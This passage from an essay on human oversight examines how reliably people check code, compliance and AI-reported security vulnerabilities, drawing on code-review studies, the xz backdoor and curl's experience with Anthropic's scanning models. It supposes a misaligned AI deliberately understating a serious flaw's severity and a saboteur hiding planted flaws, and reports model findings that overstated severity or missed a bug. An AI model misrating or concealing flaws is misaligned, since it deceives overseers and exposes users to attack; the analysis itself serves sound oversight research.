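Trying a sample is quicker but proves much less. If exactly one amount caused trouble, a million random amounts would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can be used "very effectively to show the presence of bugs", but never their absence. Luu quotes this in *Testing v. informal reasoning* to dispute a conclusion people often draw from it, that informal reasoning is more important than testing.

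For this program, reasoning works better. The repaired version subtracts only when the amount is above zero and no greater than the balance, so the new balance is lower than the old one and never negative. Otherwise, the balance stays the same. This short argument covers all 18 quintillion pairs. A clean verdict can therefore have a short proof if the program is simple and the property is precise.

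But the engineer has proved only the property she thought of. Suppose a customer with 100 dollars sends two requests for 80 at the same moment. Two copies of the program each read a balance of 100, approve the request and return a new balance of 20. The customer receives 160 dollars, and the account still shows 20. Each copy did what the engineer proved it would do, but she wrongly assumed that requests arrive one at a time, perhaps without noticing.

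Someone who suspects this flaw can demonstrate it by sending two requests at the same time, although getting the timing right may take several attempts. That is still far easier than showing that no other forgotten assumption would let a customer take too much.

### Breaches and compliance

Rules for AI developers produce the same asymmetry. One such rule is that outsiders must test each new model before release. If a developer released a model on 1 March and the outside testers began work on 20 March, two genuine documents showing those dates are enough to prove the breach. To confirm compliance, an inspector needs a test report for every model released and must know that the list of models is complete. If the developer quietly gave an untested model to a few customers under another name, she could read only accurate reports and still wrongly conclude that the developer had complied.

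But a breach isn't always easier to prove than compliance. For one named model, the developer can show compliance by producing the test report, while someone who claims that no test took place has to rule out a report she hasn't seen. The people who write the rules can make this kind of breach easier to prove by requiring developers to file the report in a public register before release. Anyone can then check whether the model's report is there, and the inspector no longer has to search the developer's offices for a missing document.

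This doesn't work as well for prohibitions. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above a certain size unless the developer gives notice. Records of one secret run would prove a breach. But a developer that has obeyed the rule can't produce a document showing that no such run took place on any computer, including any it might have rented under another name. Inspectors would need an independent way to learn which computers exist and what they have been used for.

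### Carlsmith's three kinds of domain

How easy a claim is to judge depends both on whether it has a witness and on what methods people have for weighing the evidence. Carlsmith uses the available methods to separate tasks with a number to improve from normal science and conceptual research.

His main example of a number to improve is how well a model predicts internet text. Normal science is fuzzier, because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He thinks it has still gone well because scientists can keep testing their ideas against the world and have formal methods such as mathematics. Fields where these are weaker produce weaker science. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit theories to existing data.

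Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can't evaluate by checking mathematics or testing predictions, regardless of how much insight it took. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could do both.

Carlsmith doesn't go through security and enforcement task by task, but his definitions suggest roughly the following places for them.

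| Task | How people can judge it | Kind of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Making a tool find more of a fixed set of known bugs | Count the bugs it finds | Number to improve |
| Showing that an input crashes a program | Run the program | Normal science, at its easiest |
| Showing that an attacker could exploit the crash | Try to build the attack | Normal science |
| Repairing a flaw | Repeat the attack, vary it, and test the rest of the program | Normal science |
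| Approving code as free of flaws | Read it, test it and try to break it | Normal science, with no final test |
| Comparing release dates with test records | Read the documents and look for missing ones | Close to normal science |
| Deciding whether paid contractors count as outsiders | Argue from the wording and purpose of the rule | Conceptual |
| Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release | Weigh experiments, assumptions and arguments together | Largely conceptual |

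The first row is the easiest to judge, but it can also mislead. A tool that finds 95 of 100 known bugs scores well, but the score doesn't measure how many unknown bugs the tool would miss. People can check whether an AI has improved the score, but that may not be the improvement they most wanted.

Approving code can fit within normal science, even though "no input causes trouble" is a claim about every case. Physicists accept laws about every electron without examining every electron. They make risky predictions, look hard for exceptions and grow more confident as they fail to find any. Security engineers can build confidence in a program in much the same way. The comparison fails if someone has planted a flaw, because a saboteur can deliberately hide it where the engineers won't look, and exceptions to physical laws aren't hidden on purpose. Carlsmith still thinks that experiments and formal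 methods leave a saboteur far fewer options than a purely verbal argument would.

Decisions about whether an AI system is safe enough are harder. Carlsmith lists safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, among the conceptual parts of alignment research. Much of the evidence in a safety case can come from experiments, but somebody still has to combine it into a judgment about situations nobody has tested. He notes that this is also true of safety cases for nuclear power and aerospace, even though those fields seem quite empirical. He is more optimistic about judging AI work outside alignment research, but risk evaluation may be an exception because it overlaps so much with alignment research. Mistakes here may also be harder to recover from. When AI researchers are fooled by bad work on making models more capable, a training run fails and they try again, but they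 might not get a second try after a critical flaw in a safety case.

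## How well do people find security flaws in code?

Programmers reviewing code often miss security flaws, including well-known ones that are easy to fix. Researchers can roughly estimate how often this happens by having programmers review code whose flaws the researchers already know.

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the application runs it. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the effectiveness of this review as relatively low.

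The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist, so finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean a developer is better at telling real ones from false ones. Suppose two reviewers have the same ten suspicions, and four are correct. One reports all ten, which gives her four real flaws and six false alarms. The other reports only the two she is surest about, and both are real. The first reviewer found twice as many real flaws only because she also reported suspicions she was less sure of.

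### Flaws planted in short programs

In their own experiment, Braz and colleagues compared two flaws with the same underlying cause. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, and asked them to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' vacations. The participants didn't know the study was about security. Eighty of them saw code that put whatever a user typed straight into a database query, the textbook pattern for SQL injection. The other 66 saw a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one, like the bank customer who withdraws −50 dollars.

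In the first group, 52 people (65%) found the SQL injection flaw, but only 14 (21%) in the second group found the unchecked number. In both cases the program used input without checking it first. But SQL injection is well known, and most people who caught it said that it was easy to notice or that they had come across it before. Reviewers looking at the unchecked number had to think of the attack themselves.

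The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 people, 41% of the total, missed the flaw both times, though they had only about 140 lines to search. Some people whose code had the unchecked number said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. In real work, they might have fixed that bug and believed the code was safe.

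The researchers had planted the ordinary bug to see whether participants were making an effort. About half found it, and those who did weren't significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. So carelessness probably doesn't fully explain why participants missed the vulnerability.

Many participants who found the flaw only on the second attempt said they had been looking for other things the first time. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) therefore tested how reviewers perform when they know from the start to look for security problems. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of sign-up code for an online service. The code had two planted flaws. It could write a user's email address and unencrypted password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

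| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, and the checklists added nothing significant. The shorter checklist contained only items relevant to this code, yet 22 of the 41 people who had it missed the password in the log.

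Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This figure is a ratio of odds, which can sound larger than the change in the chance of success. For example, going from 21% to 61% roughly triples the chance of finding the flaw but multiplies the odds by almost six.

Years of professional experience made no significant difference in either experiment. In the 2021 experiment, people did better if they reviewed code often or thought about vulnerabilities when writing it. In the 2022 experiment, thinking about vulnerabilities while coding again helped people find the password in the log, as did spending longer on the review. With about 150 participants and many variables, these studies could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience, but they give little support to the idea that experience alone makes a programmer a good security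 reviewer.

Most reviewers also seem not to think about security until someone mentions it. In a survey reported in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), most developers didn't name security as a focus until the researchers asked about it, and then they said they always consider it. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the use of MD5 because they assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment.

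Someone checking the work of an untrusted AI would presumably know to look for security problems, so the lower rows of the table are a better guide than the first. They are still discouraging, because about half of the reviewers who were looking for security problems missed the password in the log. The table also leaves out false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from people reporting more of everything, including harmless code.

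Adding reviewers should help, but how much depends on why people miss flaws. If five reviewers each had an independent 46% chance of noticing the password in the log, all five would miss it only about 5% of the time. But participants often said they missed flaws because they lacked knowledge, and five people who don't know that MD5 is unsafe will all miss the flaw.

### Flaws that survived in real software

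People who review real software usually know the code better than these volunteers did, and they have more at stake. The evidence on how much their reviews improve security is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite Thompson and Wagner, who studied more than 3,000 open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite Meneely and colleagues, whose work on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, contradicts earlier findings that more reviews and more reviewers make software more secure. In another study of Chromium, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. The code may have had few flaws, or few reviewers may have been looking for them.

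Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared code reviews that caught security flaws with reviews that missed them in Chromium OS, a related operating system. Reviewers missed flaws more often when the code was spread over many folders. More experienced reviewers also missed them more often, perhaps because they were given harder changes or had less time for each one. Either way, giving the job to the most experienced person doesn't guarantee a better review.

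The Heartbleed bug is a well-known example of an innocent mistake that got through review. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a message to repeat. The code didn't check that the message was as long as the sender claimed, so an attacker could send a very short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever came next in the other computer's memory, sometimes including passwords.

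A second developer reviewed this code before it went into OpenSSL, but neither he nor the author noticed the missing length check. OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014, after researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found it independently. The mistake resembles the unchecked number that only 21% of participants noticed in the 2021 experiment.

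Heartbleed shows that important code can be open to everyone for years without anyone reporting a serious flaw in it. Some of the Firefox bugs that AI helped find in 2026 had survived much longer. Heartbleed doesn't provide a false acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many people read the faulty lines in the two years they were public.

In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a set of data compression tools that comes with most Linux systems, deliberately released versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had by then contributed to the project for more than two years. The people who put together several Linux systems accepted the new versions, mostly for testing, without noticing the backdoor.

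Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. If the backdoor hadn't slowed down logins, it might have lasted much longer and reached far more computers.

Jia Tan's history of useful contributions gave people a reason to trust the new versions, but it was a bad one. The example is also weak evidence of how often reviewers catch sabotage, because nobody can count the backdoors that were never found.

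### Code written by AI

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people review AI-written code better when they know an AI wrote it. Knowing this might make them read more carefully, because they have less reason to rely on the author's reputation.

Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying the code's complexity and whether a label credited the revision to a human or an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no statistically supported effect. However, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, even though a cautious reviewer would reject work she couldn't follow.

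An earlier laboratory study gives some support to labelling AI-written code. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) reports that participants checked and repaired code better when they knew a language model had written it. They also seemed to use tools for tracing how the code fits together more often, although that difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. The study had only 28 participants, and they were fixing code that contained bugs, whereas Singh's participants had to decide whether a revision was good. People may need less prompting to look for mistakes when their task is to fix faulty code.

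People can also misjudge the security of code they write themselves. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security. This experiment predates today's much stronger coding systems and tested people writing code, so it doesn't show how confident reviewers are now. But it suggests that a programmer's confidence in their code is a poor reason to skip the review.

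Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before they join the main code. About 65% said they initially trust a pull request less if an AI wrote it. When uncertainty remains, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a human's. For AI pull requests, they were also more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves and less likely to regard test coverage as sufficient evidence.

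These are sensible habits if people have them, but the survey asked people what they do and didn't test whether they find more flaws. Most respondents to the earlier security survey didn't mention security until someone brought it up, which is a reason for caution here.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, where programmers share and develop code. About 61% had no visible review. Of those that did, 59% had reviews only from AIs, 10% only from humans, and 31% from both.

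This looks much worse than ordinary human practice, but the gap nearly disappears when both kinds of pull request come from the same projects. In those projects, the researchers counted at least one human reviewer on about 30% of AI-written pull requests and about 31% of human-written ones. People's comments differed more. About 26% of their comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to AI agents, such as telling one to fix an error, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones.

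So by this crude measure, human authors don't seem to get much more scrutiny than AIs in these projects. A developer may have read an AI's code before submitting it, which GitHub wouldn't record as a review. But Duma and colleagues also count comments like "thanks" as human review, so a recorded review doesn't mean that anybody checked the code.

### When there is more code than people can read

AI can also make review worse simply by producing more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the main code per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

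The company reached its goal after ten months. Compared with early 2025, it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

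The number of pull requests without a written comment from a human reviewer grew roughly fourfold, much more than the percentages suggest, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, reviewers commented on about 39 and left 61 without a comment. It now handles 310, and reviewers comment on 21% of them. That is about 65, more than before, but it leaves about 245 without a comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to say. But the typical reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, which looks more like people running out of time.

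The reviewers don't seem to have been going easier on AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, got about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. They didn't go through more rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Both analyses suggest that AI-written code takes more of reviewers' time, which makes the growing volume harder to handle.

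The company's merge rate stayed nearly flat despite the thinner reviews. This is weak evidence about quality, because reviewers who become less careful can merge the same share of pull requests while letting through more bad ones.

The rate of reverts is more informative. A revert undoes a merged change, often because it caused trouble. If much more faulty code had been merged, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden, large increase in code that obviously didn't work.

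These measures are much less informative about security. People revert a change when they notice a problem, but a security flaw can go unnoticed because the program still works normally for ordinary users. By this measure, the change that caused Heartbleed would have counted as a success for two years. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, and a rising number of harmless pull requests can hide an increase in bad ones. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they don't rule out that AI use lowered quality.

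This was one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, but other developers describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers with a lot of code to review, and on a wider survey. It warns that the volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said that AI reviewers helped, but those who used them didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The company StrongDM has gone further and instructed its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

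### Would expert teams do better?

Expert teams would probably do better than the participants in these experiments. Braz and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and online forums and offered only a five-dollar donation to charity for each completed review. Most people who opened the link to either study didn't finish. Those who did were new to the code and faced no consequences for missing a flaw. A security team can spend days on a piece of code, run it, attack it and ask its author questions.

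A little direct evidence suggests that expertise helps. Before the 2022 experiment, two security engineers reviewed the code without having read the checklist, and each found both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a success rate, but most of the ordinary developers who knew to look for security problems missed the password in the log. Experience with security seems to be what matters, and someone can write software for many years without gaining it.

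The experiments were also easier than real work in some respects. The researchers chose well-known flaws and wrote short programs that contained everything a reviewer needed to find them. In real software, a flaw may come from how two parts interact, even though each looks fine on its own, as with the customer who sends two withdrawal requests at once. An expert who rarely misses anything in 160 lines could miss such a flaw because some of the code involved is in a file she hasn't opened.

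So the exact percentages probably don't carry over to expert teams. The broader pattern seems more likely to carry over, since experts will also spot familiar flaws more easily than unfamiliar ones and miss more when they have too much to read. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines of code by 2026. An expert who carefully reviewed 160 lines an hour would need about 20 years of full-time work to read it all once.

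## Can people check the vulnerabilities and repairs that an AI reports?

People can usually check whether a flaw that an AI reports is real. They find it harder to judge how serious the flaw is, and harder still to confirm that a repair removes it without breaking anything else.

With an AI's report, people at least know where to look. curl, a free tool that other programs use to transfer data over the internet, has about 176,000 lines of code, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026). At 160 lines an hour, one person would need about half a year of full-time work to read it all. In November 2026, a scanning service that Anthropic runs emailed curl's maintainers a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers reached an initial verdict on all 45 over the following days and agreed that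 five were vulnerabilities.

The curl team had to make all four judgements about one finding from that autumn. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error that she had found with the same service. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could use the error to run its own code on the computer of someone sending it a file. Her report included a reproducer, a package that anyone could run to trigger the flaw. With it, the team confirmed the flaw within hours and didn't have to trust Anthropic or its AI.

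The team then rated the vulnerability "high" rather than "critical" on its four-level severity scale, because an attack would succeed only if several specific conditions held at once. An attempt would most likely just crash the program. The reproducer proves that the attack can work on a computer set up in a certain way, but not how many of curl's more than twenty billion installations are set up that way.

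After changing the code to fix the error, the team could run the reproducer again to see whether the attack still worked. But even if the attack failed, there might be another route to the same error. The repair could also have broken something else in curl, on any of the more than 110 operating systems where it runs. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks but no further, because they worried that rushing would cause new mistakes. The repaired version came out on 14 October, and Stenberg wrote that he couldn't guarantee that curl was free of other errors of this type.

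"The flaw is gone" and "everything else still works" are close to clean verdicts.

### Is the flaw real?

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic gets its model to produce evidence people can check. The model reads a program's code and runs the program on an isolated machine to test whether suspected flaws are real. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it. Another copy of the model screens out wrong or trivial reports. Most of the flaws they discuss are memory errors. The researchers had not yet found a false report in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which they credit to AddressSanitizer, a standard tool for detecting memory errors.

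Outside reviewers have confirmed most of the AI-reported vulnerabilities they checked. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had reported by 2 November. Security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each problem themselves, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

That rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed, because Anthropic doesn't choose at random but prioritizes the findings that look most severe. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, raised this problem about an earlier batch. Echo suspected that the rate might only reflect the quality of the best candidates. That is plausible, although a finding can also rank high because the model exaggerated its severity. If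 only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the overall rate would be 57%.

A confirmed finding isn't always useful. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its other totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated each other.

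A program's maintainers know it better than an outside firm does, and curl's maintainers have published their verdicts on two sets of findings from Anthropic's models. The first set came in May, when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for them, and the second is the set of 45 from November.

| Report | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
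|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In November, 41 of the 45 findings in curl (91%) pointed to real problems, close to the firms' confirmation rate of 94.2%. But only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix. That rate is therefore not the share of findings that are security holes worth fixing, which was far lower for curl.

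curl isn't a typical program, though. By May, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in it, so many of the easier flaws were gone. The low share of vulnerabilities also isn't peculiar to Anthropic's models. In Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, he describes a week that a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer sent 22 issues, and at the time of the email the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

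The three false positives in May concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. A witness might have confirmed everything the AI said about the program's behavior, but it couldn't have shown whether that behavior was a flaw or a known limitation. To tell the difference, a checker has to know what the program is supposed to do.

Even experts who know this can change their minds. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability in curl, then decided it was just a bug and withdrew the confirmation (Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

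Reports of finding nothing are much harder to check. The May scan of curl found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In its write-up, the AI attributed this to the project's strong defences and listed curl's code for HTTP/2, a common way of exchanging data with websites, among the areas it had covered. The serious memory error that Tong reported four months later was in that code. If the error was already there in May, the scan missed it, and readers could not have known that from the write-up.

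People outside these projects can check very little for now, because Anthropic withholds most details until maintainers have had time to fix the flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that the company was in effect asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes. When Anthropic releases a finding, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match shows that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, but it doesn't show that the flaw was real.

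Outsiders can look for signs of trouble in the public list. In September, Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, and questioned whether the confirmation rate could be as high as Anthropic claimed. Some of the 245 may have been false, but the count doesn't show how many, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or if someone edited its details and so created a new entry.

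### How serious is it?

Early figures suggested that people and the AI nearly always agreed about severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. The researchers wrote that if this level of agreement held for the remaining findings, they would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities.

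Reviewers later agreed less often with the model's severity ratings. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and rated 1,094 of those high or critical. They rated the other 493, or 31% of the real flaws, lower. In April, reviewers had changed the rating of only about 22 of 198 reports, in either direction. Perhaps the early reports were unusually clear. The model's rating may also have influenced the reviewers if they saw it before choosing their own.

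Agreement appears even lower when the model's severity ratings are compared with those of maintainers. Echo compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers for 27 flaws that had received CVE numbers. Help Net Security reports that the ratings differed for 14 flaws, and that the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those. The model had rated eight flaws critical, and only one kept that rating. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

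Echo and VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, both sell security products, and VulnCheck's products help customers decide which vulnerabilities matter most. Echo and Garrity also had to rely on the minority of findings with published ratings, which may not resemble the rest. But Anthropic's own figures from May point to the same conclusion.

One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, which companies use to run long sequences of automated tasks. The model rated it critical because an attacker could interfere with other customers' tasks. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a powerful internal credential that outsiders don't normally have. The model may have been right about what the code allowed, but its rating didn't account for how hard it would be to get that credential.

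Maintainers don't always know how people use their software either. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the curl team doesn't know users' circumstances, so it rates each problem by considering only curl itself. The same flaw might be harmless in a television and serious in a server that handles payments, so a single rating can't be right for both.

The standard for what counts as a vulnerability also changes. The curl team has been raising the threshold for its lowest severity level and now dismisses far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, partly because it receives so many reports. Stenberg says that about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 were "just a bug", compared with 80% of the November findings. He thinks the AI called things vulnerabilities far too readily, but also says readers should consider the team's new standard. A year earlier, the same experts might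 have confirmed more than five of the 45.

Understated ratings are more dangerous than overstated ones, but so far they seem far rarer. The curl team now relies on that rarity. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and only more serious ones in private. Stenberg sees little risk that someone will publish a serious flaw by mistake, because researchers almost never understate their findings.

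But most of those researchers wanted their findings to look important. A misaligned AI might want a serious flaw to look minor, so that people publish it early or take longer to repair it. The team would need to rate an untrusted AI's findings in private before applying the same rule to them, and that rating is some of the work the team was trying to reduce.

### Does the patch work, and does it break anything?

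If the engineer who repaired the bank program had made it refuse only withdrawals of exactly −50 dollars, the AI's original demonstration would no longer work, but a customer could still withdraw −49. This mistake is easy to notice in a four-line program, but in a large one, a repair might stop the attack described in the report and leave the flaw exploitable through a file that the reviewer never reads.

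Stenberg's experience suggests that AI-written patches are often useful but rarely complete. In May he wrote that such a patch "usually is not a 100% fix". Several of the November findings came with patches, and a few were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the repair. Stenberg still encourages people to send patches, because even one that fixes most of the problem helps the team understand it.

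In one of the 45 findings, the AI urged the maintainers to replace correct code with a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it was warning about. The maintainers caught the mistake, presumably because they understood why the code worked as it did. Someone who knew less about curl might have accepted the patch and believed it made the program safer. Testing might not have helped, because the harmful change would have passed a test based on the same misunderstanding.

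A patch can also remove a flaw and still cause trouble for users. Web addresses that end in a dot have caused several security problems in curl. One of the repairs released in June makes curl drop the dot from certain addresses and continue. At least one user complained, having expected curl to report an error. Stenberg had chosen what browsers seem to do, but he accepts that the best approach isn't settled. Whether this patch broke something depends on what people think curl should have done.

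More dangerous side effects can stay hidden for years. Carlini and colleagues describe a 2003 mistake in FFmpeg that was harmless until somebody reorganised the code in 2010 and turned it into a vulnerability. Automated tests and human reviewers then missed it for 16 years. The 2010 change wasn't a security patch, but a patch could do the same thing.

A single attack that still works is enough to show that a repair is incomplete. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their repairs, many researchers now have AIs search the repairs for omissions and similar mistakes. This is useful, but it happens after release, when attackers can run the same search. One reason to handle minor flaws in public is to get this scrutiny earlier, while the team can still change the repair.

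These cases don't show how often people accept faulty AI-written patches. Stenberg doesn't report how many were good or bad. Anthropic says that customers used its model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but some of those patches may not work.

### When there are too many good reports

For a while, the curl team's main problem with AI was false reports. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. By Stenberg's count, it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. During 2025 the team began receiving many worthless AI-written reports, and it ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

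The curl project also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many projects, and used GitHub instead. Stenberg (2026) admits in *curl security moves again* that this was a mistake. The team went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards, and from then on the reports were much better. By April, junk reports were no longer a problem, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*.

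Ending the bounty may have put off people who sent in reports they didn't understand. But the AIs were improving at the same time, and Mozilla's engineers also noticed that AI-written reports had become much more accurate, so curl's experience doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty.

The better reports were so numerous that they created a different problem. In May the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. The reports were typically long and detailed, and Stenberg's wife had become concerned about his working hours. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. By October the main maintainers were again close to their limit, and they made the less serious reports public, partly in the hope that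 other people would help.

A worthless report can waste an hour, but a correct one may need several people to agree on its severity, write and test a repair, and explain the flaw to users. In May the team spent hours narrowing five claimed vulnerabilities to one. AIs now write good reproducers, which used to be a difficult part of a researcher's job. These make it quicker to judge whether a report is correct, but they help less with the later steps. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 November findings, the team had initially assessed all of them but still had 11 bugs to deal with.

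Anthropic says human review of the findings is the slowest step in its process. The firms had examined about 17% of the candidates by November, and Anthropic was holding back many confirmed bugs because nobody had the capacity to report them. Because of this delay, some reports arrive after the flaw has been patched, and Garrity found 18 such cases.

Writing repairs seems to limit maintainers at least as much as checking reports does. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed. Schneier found the low number odd and thought there was "something fishy" about the data.

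Anthropic's reasonable explanation was that most reports were recent, maintainers were overloaded, and it had probably missed some patches released without an announcement. (It uses Claude to look for those.) But the proportion hadn't risen by November, when maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or 12%. Many of these reports were also recent, and they include minor flaws that a busy maintainer might sensibly leave for later.

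Releasing a repair also takes time. curl normally puts out a new version every eight weeks, and its team cut this to six for the serious flaw in September. Users then have to install the new version, but Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix.

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* states Anthropic's policy of providing reports that people have reviewed and sending them at a pace that maintainers can manage. In April Carlini and colleagues warned that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human review. By November it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 63%, to maintainers without the firms' independent check. Some maintainers had asked for this. The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate doesn't cover those findings, so the maintainers have to work out for themselves which are real.

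## How well do people judge whether a standard has been met?

Deciding whether an organisation meets a standard involves establishing the facts, interpreting the rule and checking that nothing has been overlooked. Suppose a rule requires restaurants to keep cold food below 5°C. An inspector measures the temperature of the food in the refrigerator. If a cook took a salad out ten minutes ago, she has to decide whether the rule covers it. She also needs to know whether there is a second refrigerator in the basement.

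As with the AI inspector that counted contractors as outsiders, readers can question her reasons for ignoring the salad, but they can't tell from her report whether a temperature is false or she missed a refrigerator. People checking an AI's inspection would have to make the same judgments, so it matters how well people make them now.

Inspectors can also fail because they can't tell whether there is a breach or because they have a reason not to report it. Training may help an inspector who misreads a thermometer, but not one who reads it correctly and writes down a different number.

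### Establishing the facts

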